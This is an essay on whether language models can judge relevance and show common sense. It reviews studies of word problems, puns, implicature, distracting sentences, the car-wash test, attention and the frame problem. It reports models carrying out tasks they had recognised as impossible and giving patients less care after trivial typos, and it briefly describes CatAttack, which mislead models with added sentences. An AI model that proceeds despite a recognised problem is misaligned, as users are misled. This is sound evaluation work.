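Boden's claim that language requires judgements of relevance is well supported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the point to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people interpret one another by assuming that the speaker is trying to communicate sensibly. An item in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) illustrates this. Betsy has been to a talent show in which your friend Alex took part. You ask how Alex's performance was, and she replies, "Danny's performance was excellent."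 Taken literally, this does not answer the question. A listener who assumes that Betsy is being sensible will look for a reason she changed the subject and conclude that she does not want to talk about Alex's performance.

Planning needs such judgements too, as Dennett's robots show. The claim is only partly true of creativity, and Boden's own article gives two exceptions. She praised Ernest Edmonds's computer-generated stripes of changing colour, which a Washington exhibition showed beside work by Mark Rothko, and Richard Brown's Mimetic Starfish, made for the Millennium Dome in London. She explained that neither needs a subtle appreciation of relevance, because the stripes represent nothing and the starfish has no specific cultural associations. Go is another exception, because its rules define success and a program does not have to work that out. Google's program AlphaGo beat a professional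 player for the first time in the month Boden's article appeared, and it later made a move against Lee Sedol that onlookers called beautiful.

The claim about consequences is the weakest premise. Complete knowledge of consequences is not sufficient for judging relevance, as Dennett's well-informed robot R1D1 shows. It is also not necessary, since people lack it and still notice that a couple may be distracted from picking blackberries. Boden's condition fits the original, logical frame problem better than the larger problem of relevance. People cope with that larger problem using partial knowledge, so the lack of complete knowledge cannot by itself explain why a machine could not do the same.

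Boden's remaining premise is that statistics can weigh relevance but cannot supply understanding. Whether statistical methods can produce understanding depends partly on what understanding is, but her examples also imply predictions about behaviour, namely that a program will add up the blackberries, miss the joke and fail to notice the irony. Researchers have since tested models on material of each kind.

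### Word problems that need more than arithmetic

The published problems most similar to the blackberry question come from mathematics education. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each, and sorted the 7,175 answers by hand. Most of the problems need only arithmetic. Others, which they call contextual, have an obvious calculation that leads to an unrealistic answer. In one, Steve buys four planks of 2.5 metres and wants to know how many one-metre planks he can get. Dividing the total length by one gives ten, but each plank yields only two, so the answer is eight. In another, Sven's record for 50 metres breaststroke is 54 seconds, and the solver has to say how long he will take to swim 200 metres. Multiplying by four gives 216 seconds, but swimmers slow down as they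 tire. In both this problem and the blackberry question, it is easy to make the mistake of treating a person's rate of work as constant.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the models, took the real situation into account in 47% of its answers to contextual problems, while o3, a 2025 model that works through intermediate steps before answering, did so in 85%. The models did worse on nonsensical problems, such as a question that gives the number of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. They generally refused to answer when the question plainly had nothing to do with the numbers, but even o3 calculated an answer to 29% of the nonsensical problems.

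The table compares a standard set of school problems with 39 classic problems, nearly all of them contextual or nonsensical. It gives the percentage of answers that the researchers judged acceptable.

| Model | School problems (GSM8K) | Classic problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 71.8 |
| o3 | 98.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

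The five models made 25 attempts at one classic problem, and only one attempt, by GPT-5, was correct. In the problem, a man wants to stretch a rope between two poles 12 metres apart but has only pieces 1.5 metres long. Eight pieces add up to exactly 12 metres, which leaves no rope for the knots.

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that the models have mastered a superficial procedure and do not make sense of the problems. They argue that a language model turns text directly into a solution and uses the real-world context only when the problem cannot be solved otherwise. Their own results are hard to reconcile with this. The plank problem can be "solved" by simple division, yet o3 usually went beyond the simple calculation in problems of this type. Some of these problems may have been in its training data, since they come from studies published between 1980 and 1997. The researchers allowed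 for this with the problems they took from PISA, an international school test, by writing new versions with the same mathematics. They did not rewrite the classic problems, so the 80% figure may overstate the models' ability.

The wrong answers are also ambiguous. In the original French study, 78% of first- and second-graders calculated the captain's age. Strohmaier and colleagues point out that such pupils may know the answer makes no sense, but give it because they are expected to produce a number in a mathematics lesson. The models had a similar cue, since each request began by describing the task as a mathematical word problem. Some answers fit this explanation. In one case, GPT-4.1 wrote that a negative number of peaches was unusual, then continued the calculation. Wu and colleagues found the same behavior in newer models.

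By 2025, it was no longer true that an AI would simply add up the blackberries. The better models usually allowed for the real situation in such problems, probably more often than schoolchildren would, although Strohmaier and colleagues did not test any children. Boden's point still holds in part, because numbers in a question continue to lead models to do calculations that a sensible adult would question.

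### Puns, irony and hints

A model that explains the "nickers" joke may be repeating an explanation from its training text, so a useful test needs jokes that are new to it or sentences that only look like jokes. *Pun Unintended* (2025) uses both. On existing collections, the models distinguished puns from other sentences with an average accuracy above 83%. Accuracy was 15% lower on a new set of examples built on patterns common in English puns, and 50% lower on a second new set, made of sentences altered slightly so that they only looked like puns. Changing the answer in Boden's joke to "a pair of burglars", for example, would keep the form but remove the double meaning, so a model that still called it a pun would be responding to the form.

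The models also had to explain the puns, and only three of them picked out the right words in more than 70% of cases. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) also reports that most models can recognise the word that carries a pun, but often analyse its two meanings inadequately or mistake the type of pun. When models write puns, they tend to reuse the same words. This repetition is a small instance of the fault Boden described when she called computer-written novels "horrifically bland", although she was writing about much cruder programs.

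The results for irony are better. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested models on five kinds of indirect language, including irony, metaphor and deceit. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4o (released in 2024) did worse than people on irony. It matched human accuracy when the prompt included instructions to reason according to a theory of how people work out what a speaker means. Grice's theory generally helped more than Sperber and Wilson's. The prompt added no information about the situations in the test, so the model must already have been able to use the relevant clues but failed to do so without help. This is progress beyond what Boden described. But common sense includes applying what one knows without being told to, so the score with ordinary prompts is the relevant one for judging whether GPT-4o has it.

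Results are also mixed on tests of hints. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) compared how five models and people interpret remarks that imply more than they state. GPT-4o agreed closely with the human interpretations in all three categories of remark, while smaller models agreed less and less consistently. The researchers warn that they wrote the prompts themselves, and that agreement on them should not be taken for fully human-like competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models score well below people overall on such tasks, but it relies on work from 2024 for this. Training can narrow the gap. In *Understand the Implication* (2025), models trained on written-out reasoning recovered implied meanings 11.12% better than models trained on labelled answers alone.

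These tests are easier than Boden's examples in one respect. In the item about Betsy and Alex, the person or model chooses from four interpretations, one of which is right. Nobody gives the blackberry pickers a list of possible distractions, and a DJ has to think of the sweet song as well as see why it would be funny after "Eleanor Rigby". A high score on multiple-choice questions shows that a model can recognise what is relevant among given options, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have thought of it without them.

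Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the failures are weak evidence about the best current models. The successes are more lasting evidence, because a single system that passes refutes the claim that no AI can. AI can now understand irony, at least as tests measure it. The evidence on puns is less favourable, because models scored well on familiar kinds of joke but much worse on imitations.

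### The forecast and the question of principle today

Boden's picture of many separate, narrow intelligences is out of date, because a single language model can now interpret a hint, solve a school problem and write a program. The abstract of her lecture also mentioned the lack of a semantic web, a version of the web in which people label information so that machines can process its meaning. Language models learned these skills mostly from ordinary text, without such labels.

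This undermines one of her reasons for the forecast more than the forecast itself. She expected that more computing power and data would not be enough without a complete theory of human psychology. Nobody has such a theory, but models trained with more computing power and data can do much of what her examples called for. New ideas also contributed, including the attention mechanism and training by reward, so she was right that hardware alone would not be enough. But these ideas were about how to train networks, and they left most of human psychology unexplained.

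No one yet knows whether human-level AI will arrive within a century. When Epoch AI tried models on its own work, they fell short of its standard for employees, which fits Boden's view that breadth is the hard part. But the length of the software tasks that models can finish has grown from minutes to days in under four years. Boden's statement that AGI was not on the horizon was reasonable given the systems of 2015. Someone who repeats it today needs new evidence, because most of the failures she cited have been fixed or now happen only occasionally.

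Her two explanations of why relevance is hard lead to different expectations. If the obstacle is complexity, larger and better-trained models should keep improving at tasks like hers, as they have so far. If relevance depends on a form of life, models might match people on many tests but still go wrong when what is relevant depends on what people need or fear. The improvement to date favours the first explanation but does not exclude the second, because people's writing reveals much about their needs, and models can learn from it.

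Boden later put more weight on needs. In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, she said that a fundamental difference between AI systems and people is that "computers can't care". She argued that people's caring is based on needs they largely share, and that they accept goals only in relation to those needs. She had long known that a program can rank goals. In the interview with Oxford University Press, she described MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid in charge of several babies. It has to decide which tasks are urgent and which it can ignore, for instance when one baby wants feeding and another is about to fall into a ditch. MINDER can put the second baby first although nothing is at stake for the program. Boden's later claim concerns where such priorities come from, and MINDER's came from its programmers.

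## How a language model selects what matters, and where it fails

MINDER's programmers wrote its priorities, whereas a large language model learns during training what to take into account when it answers a question. Much of this selection happens in attention, the mechanism that weighs the tokens of a text against one another. Attention works only on text the model already has, so it helps more directly with ignoring irrelevant facts in that text than with supplying unstated ones.

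### Attention, step by step

Text enters the network as one vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. An attention head, the part of the network that carries out one round of selection, multiplies each token's vector by three tables of trained weights to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a catalogue label, and the value like the contents filed under that label.

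To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the token's own key and with the key of each earlier token. This means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product indicates a close match.

Suppose the text is "car is dirty", each word is one token, and the vectors have *d* = 4 entries. The query for "dirty" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "car", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "dirty" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "is", so their dot products with the query are 4, 2 and 0. The head divides these by √*d* = 2 to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, 11.11. Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show what happens to them.

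| Token | Dot product | Score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 |
| dirty | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 20 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 30 |

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.09 × 30, or about 14.2. The network adds this output to its running description of "dirty", which now contains some information about the car. One formula covers all the tokens at once:

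Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√*d*)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. QKᵀ is the table of dot products between every query and every key.

Dividing by √*d* keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The imbalance would tend to be greater for vectors with more entries, because their dot products tend to be larger. With 128 entries, scores of about 11 would be common. Since *e*¹¹ is about 60,000, one token would often get nearly all the weight, and training could hardly change that.

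A large model has dozens of layers, each with many heads. Between rounds of attention, each token's vector also passes through ordinary units, which can add information that the text doesn't contain.

Backpropagation adjusts the tables that produce the queries, keys and values along with all the other weights, without anyone specifying which tokens are relevant. If *w* is a token's weight, *v* its value and *o* the head's output, then the output changes at a rate of *w* × (*v* − *o*) as the token's score rises. For "is", the rate is 0.09 × (30 − 14.2), or about 1.4. For "car", it is about −2.8. If a higher output would have led to a better prediction of the next token, training raises the score of "is" and lowers the score of "car". A head learns to favour whatever reduced error or increased reward in training, which matches relevance only as far as the training material makes the two coincide.

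### What an attention weight leaves out

A word's weight is an imperfect measure of its influence on the model's output. In the example, "is" has only 9% of the weight but contributes 19% of the head's output, because its value is large. Later layers may also discard what a head passes on. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a head cannot completely exclude a sentence irrelevant to the question.

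A better way to find out what a model relies on is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with the car-wash question. When they blanked out the distance or replaced it with something vaguer, all seven models moved towards driving. Changing the goal of washing the car had smaller effects, in different directions. The size of the difference between the two effects depended heavily on the replacement wording, so the researchers treat it only as a rough indication that the distance influenced the answers more than the goal did.

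*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports similar experiments, in which putting an irrelevant or random passage before a factual question slightly lowered the score of the correct token in most of the models tested. But a passage could also help without containing the answer. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". After a sentence stating that the primary language of Russia is Russian, "Spanish" became more likely. The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language.

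Unstated facts are a different problem. The text of the car-wash question doesn't include the fact that the car has to be there, so no head can attend to it. The fact has to come from the trained weights, as the network processes "wash" and "car" together, or from intermediate reasoning. Once a model writes that the car must be at the car wash, those words become part of the text, and attention can use them when the model produces its answer.

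*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* gives some evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving, the correct answer, in 20 trials of the question alone. It recommended driving in 85% of trials when the prompt made it write down the situation and the goal of the task before choosing an action, but in only 30% when the prompt instead supplied details about the car, including where it was parked.

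### Arithmetic with an extra sentence

Researchers have studied distraction mostly with school arithmetic, where it is easy to add a sentence that leaves the answer unchanged. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) starts from 100 problems that models of the time could solve. In one, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. The researchers varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences to produce 58,052 problems and tested models on 4,000 of them.

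With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of a set of arithmetic word problems, but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem also said that a neighbour buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $960 under one prompting method.

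The model solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. Each problem had about 40 versions, each with a sentence added, so even a solver that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer out of 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%, or to 93.4% when the model was also prompted to break the problem into parts. So the model could usually find the right solution, but not reliably in a single attempt.

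*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on arithmetic word problems with added details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested. The drop was more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small model, and was also significant for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not restore their accuracy.

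Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. School problems normally include only the numbers needed for the solution, so a model that imitates solutions will find a use for every number. They conclude that the models do not really reason and that further training would not easily fix the problem. The explanation is plausible, but the conclusion about training has not held up well. If the fault comes from school problems leaving out irrelevant information, an obvious remedy is to train on problems that include it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated such problems, controlling the exact number of distractors and where they entered the reasoning. Models trained on problems with strong distractors became harder to distract, even on kinds of problem outside their training set.

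Children make the same mistake, as the pupils who calculated the captain's age show. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information significantly lowered the accuracy of some children and even adults. The mistake is understandable, since people normally mention things because they matter, and a pupil may take the small kiwis as a hint. So being distractible doesn't prove that a reasoner does not understand arithmetic at all. We can't conclude that people are as distractible as the models were, because neither Shi and colleagues nor Mirzadeh and colleagues gave their problems to people, although Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names.

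By 2025 the strongest models worked through problems at length before answering, and researchers had to look harder for sentences that would mislead them. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* with a program called CatAttack. It tested added text on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then used the successful additions on stronger models. Ending a mathematics problem with "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

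The doubling started from a low rate. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, three such additions raised DeepSeek R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%. One of the three, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", is a false hint rather than an irrelevant remark, and it would mislead many people too. R1 still got more than 95% of the problems right, even though a program had selected the added sentences for their power to mislead. The problems differ from those of 2023, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but R1's loss of three points is much smaller than the earlier loss of 23.

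Additions that weren't designed to mislead affect newer models even less. Li and colleagues added a pointless clause to their everyday scenarios, for example that a couch "has a light gray fabric cover". Across ten models, this changed the results by about two percentage points at most. Numbers that could be used in a calculation still cause more trouble. Wu and colleagues found that models attempted impossible tasks more often when the request contained more of these numbers.

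### Patients' messages with typing errors

In medicine, a detail that should make no difference can change how a patient is treated. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took cancer patients' questions and health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. They altered the messages in nine ways, such as changing the patient's gender, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and making the language more colourful or more hesitant. They then used four models, including GPT-4, to judge whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit or receive further resources.

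The alterations shifted the advice about managing at home by about 7 to 9% on average, with shifts of 12.9% for colourful language and 6.4% for extra spaces. Many of the shifts were towards less care. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones when the messages contained extra spaces.

Some of these details could be relevant. A doctor might reasonably consider a patient's evident anxiety, and the same symptom can have different likely causes in women and men even when both can have the disease. Llama-3-8B also rewrote the messages to change the tone or the patient's gender, and its colourful versions were about 15% longer than the originals on the cancer questions. The typing errors and spaces are more convincing evidence because ordinary software inserted them without changing the content. A typing error shifted the home-care advice by 7%, which is hard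 to justify medically.

Such influences can affect doctors too, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians when gender, style and format are changed. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes of gender and style altered the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. In this case, then, the fact that people are also distracted does not excuse the models. However, the evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-4 and Llama 3 models that Gourabathina and colleagues tested are now far behind the best.

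### The walk to the car wash

The car-wash question tests whether a model can supply an unstated fact. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes Opper's test, in which each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 models chose "drive", the correct answer, on the first attempt, but only five of these chose it in all ten further attempts. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten, and 33 models were right in none.

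The models' explanations show that a right answer can be luck. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the right answer, to drive, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. In the ten later attempts it gave the same argument and concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash but still chose "walk".

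Opper also had a survey company ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. The comparison is weaker than the sample size suggests because, according to a commenter on Hacker News, the company shows its questions inside mobile apps as an alternative to ads, and respondents have no incentive to answer correctly. If 57% of them had answered at random and the rest correctly, 71.5% would still have chosen "drive". Li and colleagues' trained, paid raters chose the cautious action in 96.5% of ratings where a hidden requirement applied. That figure is somewhat inflated, but people who are paying attention probably do far better than 71.5%.

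### Whether the question is fair

Some readers objected that the question omits the car's location. Another commenter on Hacker News reported that GPT-5.2 recommended driving once told that the car was at home. In the Opper test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which makes sense if the car is already there.

But ambiguity can't account for most of the failures, though it may account for some. A person whose car is already at the car wash has no reason to ask whether to drive there, unless they have a second car. Many of the wrong answers also listed saving fuel as a benefit of walking, which makes sense only if the user could have driven. And in most trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still didn't recommend driving when it was told where the car was parked.

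Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using only scenarios on which at least four out of five raters agreed. They also sorted the hidden requirements into five types. Models did worst when an object had to be present at the destination, as at the car wash. On a set of 142 questions, 14 models averaged 61.5% on this type and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four, which included a shop being closed and an item being too heavy to carry. Accuracy also fell as the wording favoured the wrong choice more strongly. In scenarios written in three versions, it was 84.3% when the misleading detail was weak, 76.1% when it was moderate and 70.0% when it was strong ("literally 50 meters from my front door").

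The form of the test matters as much as the wording. When Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, only one of the seven models, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason, it chose "drive" once in ten attempts. Even its success in Li and colleagues' test came mostly from its weak preference for walking. For a coffee shop ten metres away, it favoured walking by only about 2.5 to one, while the other models did so by about 100 to one or more. The need for the car therefore had to shift its preference only modestly to change its answer.

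DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the human raters on Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, but it avoided only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks, one of which involves refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard items, which explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Li and colleagues offered two options, one of which was right, whereas models in Wu and colleagues' test had to point out the problem themselves and refuse what looked like a request for a calculation. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway.

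### How far newer models have recovered

Models still got the question wrong in Opper's later polls. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. These polls include small, cheap models, so they are little evidence of how the best ones perform. On the 142 questions from Li and colleagues, when an object had to be present, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91.1% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 31.7%. On the paired scenarios, two of the ten models almost never missed a hidden requirement of any type.

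Part of the recovery may come from training data, because the question and its answer have been widely discussed online since February 2026. A model trained on those discussions can answer correctly without working anything out, so a less famous question is a better test. Li and colleagues asked models whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the average model chose "drive" only 46% of the time. They used the versions available in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

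Instructions that seem to fix the fault need a similar check. Telling a model to list the conditions for reaching the goal can make it more cautious whether or not caution is needed. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations made a model better at telling whether the requirement held. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 apply absent requirements 31 percentage points more often.

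This casts some doubt on the success of the prompts that made Claude set out the task first, because the experimenter asked only the version of the question in which driving is right. The doubt is smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that, with the short prompt, this model mentioned in every trial that the car had to be there. Inside one of the longer prompts, it mentioned this in seven of 20 trials and recommended driving in only two of those seven, so, as with GLM-5.1, stating the relevant fact did not guarantee an answer that followed from it.

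### Whether attention dissolves the frame problem

Dennett's robot R2D1 ran out of time because it had to derive each consequence and then label it irrelevant. A language model doesn't get stuck in this way. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention head makes about 500,000 comparisons, which takes a modern chip a fraction of a second. Any token can affect any later one, so a remark about a football match can influence a later answer about beer. The model uses its stored knowledge by passing every token through the same weights, rather than by looking up facts one at a time. For a network of a given size, this takes the same time however many facts training has stored in the weights.

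This resembles a proposal older than today's language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested answering the frame problem with a form of attention that selects what to ignore. Many specialised processes work in parallel and compete to broadcast their results to all the others, so no central process has to examine everything. Applied to language models, the idea is that learned sensitivity to context replaces the search that made the robots fail. On this view, the frame problem arises only for programs that reason from lists of statements, so language models do not face it.

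*Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the old problem has returned in a new form, the "prediction frame problem". It argues that a model's abilities are tied to its initial data and architecture. People keep using words for changing goals and in new contexts that nobody can list in advance. A model trained once on a fixed collection of text can produce fluent language, but it cannot learn from these new uses as they arise. Mirzadeh and colleagues' explanation of the kiwi error is a specific case of this argument. In their account, the models had learned what to select from problems in which someone had already removed everything irrelevant.

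Chow's distinction between the computational and the epistemological problem helps to settle part of this dispute. Attention largely solves the computational problem, since a model finishes each step in a predictable time. The problem partly returns when a model reasons at length before answering, because something has to determine when it stops, but training by reward can adjust this too. The epistemological problem is whether a model considers mostly what is relevant. Speed doesn't solve it, since a system can act quickly and still overlook something relevant, as R1 did when it took the bomb with it.

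On this epistemological problem, the experiments support parts of both views. As *Machines of Meaning* would predict, the failures are concentrated in cases where familiar wording suggests the wrong answer. The associations behind these errors are normally right, since short distances usually go with walking and numbers in a school problem usually belong in the calculation. But *Machines of Meaning* goes too far in claiming that models are confined to their original data. A model can use new information in its text, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can work out the goal and rules of a game it has not seen. Training by reward is not limited to existing text either.

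*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* tests models directly on the frame problem, using a prompt in ordinary language without worked examples. Such a test is limited because any written version of Dennett's story has to mention the bomb, so the model chooses among a few stated facts instead of searching through everything the robot knows. The story is also well known, so a model may have read the right answer during training.

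Dennett complained that programs built on stereotypes needed a new patch from a designer for every unexpected case. Training on distractors could be the same kind of patch, if it removed only the errors that someone had thought to include. Yang and colleagues found that it also improved results on unfamiliar kinds of problem, which suggests that it does more than this, at least in arithmetic. A program can generate any number of arithmetic problems with their answers, but there is no such program for everyday situations. Someone had to think of the car wash question before anyone could test models on it, and models that now correctly advise driving to the car wash still often advise walking across the street for new tyres.

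## Common sense and the attempts to test it

An adult who understands why the car has to go to the car wash does not need a separate lesson about the tyre shop. Common sense makes the second lesson unnecessary. It requires both everyday knowledge and the ability to apply that knowledge unprompted. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have tried to write this knowledge down and to test programs for it. Programs now pass most of the older tests, and researchers disagree about what that proves.

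### What the term covers

A person or a model can know an everyday fact and still fail to use it. Many models failed in this way on Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks, so by the definition above they lacked common sense in those cases.

Common sense is also shared, because people rely on one another to have it. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gives the example of a customer who orders a birdcage. If the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, because the bird might fly away. If the builder includes a top and the customer won't pay the full price because the bird is a penguin and doesn't need one, the judge will side with the builder. Nobody has to mention that a bird can fly, but a customer whose bird can't fly has to say so if it matters. This convention works only if both people know what birds normally do and each expects the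 other to know it.

McCarthy uses MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, to show that expertise is different from common sense. In its own field, MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss first. Knowing how cholera kills takes medical knowledge, but anyone knows that killing the bacteria doesn't help a patient who has already died. MYCIN had no way to represent death, or even doctors and hospitals. McCarthy thought it could still do reasonably well if the doctor supplied the common sense. He generalized this in *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), writing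 that until programs have common sense, a person must use their own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation.

Relevance differs from common sense because it also matters in fields where everyday knowledge is no help. A chess program can find the one pawn that decides a game without having any common sense. But common sense depends on relevance, because a person who knows many everyday facts still has to think of the right one at the right time.

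The phrase "common sense" has other meanings, and *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) lists eight. Aristotle meant the faculty that combines the senses, so that a person perceives a single cat instead of a separate shape, sound and feel of fur. Philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment meant beliefs that everyone holds and nobody has to justify. The Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico meant the moral sense that binds a community together. Bauer also lists judgement that falls between intuition and formal analysis, a philosophy that sides with ordinary people against sceptics and dogmatists, the subject matter of social psychology, and an appeal to quarrelling parties to be reasonable. The last entry is "what AI aims to simulate", which Bauer warns can turn into the claim that common sense is only what AI can do.

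Bauer places most AI research in the Scottish tradition because it tries to give a machine a stock of background knowledge. A high score on the usual tests is therefore weak evidence of common sense as Vico meant it. His warning also applies to the tests, because researchers who name a test after common sense may start to treat the score as common sense itself.

### Writing it down

In 1958 McCarthy presented "Programs with Common Sense" at a conference in England. The paper proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. By his definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky described the programming language for the Advice Taker as one that "will be used",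 so the program was still a plan at that point, although Bauer describes it as one they had written.

McCarthy's main example was a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program was meant to take statements about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about what walking and driving achieve, and conclude that the man should walk to his car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, asked why the man shouldn't call a taxi or cancel his flight. He also asked how a machine that had stored millions of facts would pick out the few it needed as premises. McCarthy replied that the example was deliberately simple and that solving the difficulties at this level would make it easy to add complexity later. The second claim was too optimistic, because Bar-Hillel had described the problem of relevance, which gets harder as the number of facts grows.

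Douglas Lenat started Cyc in the mid-1980s to supply a computer with everyday knowledge, which his staff wrote by hand in a logical language. From the statements that every tree is a plant and that all plants eventually die, Cyc can deduce that trees die. Its statements are divided into contexts, so it can hold that Dracula is a vampire in a novel and that vampires don't exist in the real world. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the project would need about 250,000 rules. By his death in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years of work.

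Cyc had practical uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. But its knowledge always had gaps, and it never reached the point of learning most new facts by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. In a well-known story from its early years, a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, and Cyc asked whether he was still a person while he shaved. Its knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as one object because nobody had entered the fact that holding a thing doesn't make it part of you. It is hard to tell how common such gaps were, because outsiders could seldom test the full system. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

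Later work shows that programs of this kind lose accuracy mainly in translating sentences into logic. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a reasoning program from 2019 that answered 84.2% of a set of common-sense questions when people translated the sentences and supplied the background facts, which was harder than making the deductions. When software did the translation, the program answered fewer than half.

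### A test meant to be hard to fake

The questions in that set were Winograd schemas. Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed them around 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Back To The Real AI*, Marshall's review of Levesque's 2017 book, explains that Levesque objected to the Turing test because it rewards deception. A program can do well by joking, changing the subject or pretending to be someone the judge expects little from. Kocijan and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which some people declared a winner although it was clearly not intelligent. Levesque wanted questions that were trivial to mark and impossible to evade.

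His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what "it" refers to. An object doesn't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small, so "it" must be the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" must be the suitcase. The two versions have the same grammar and the same nouns, so any clue other than the changed word points to the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. For example, a program that always picks the nearest noun will get exactly one version of each pair right. The test used one randomly chosen version of each pair, so this program would be right about half the time.

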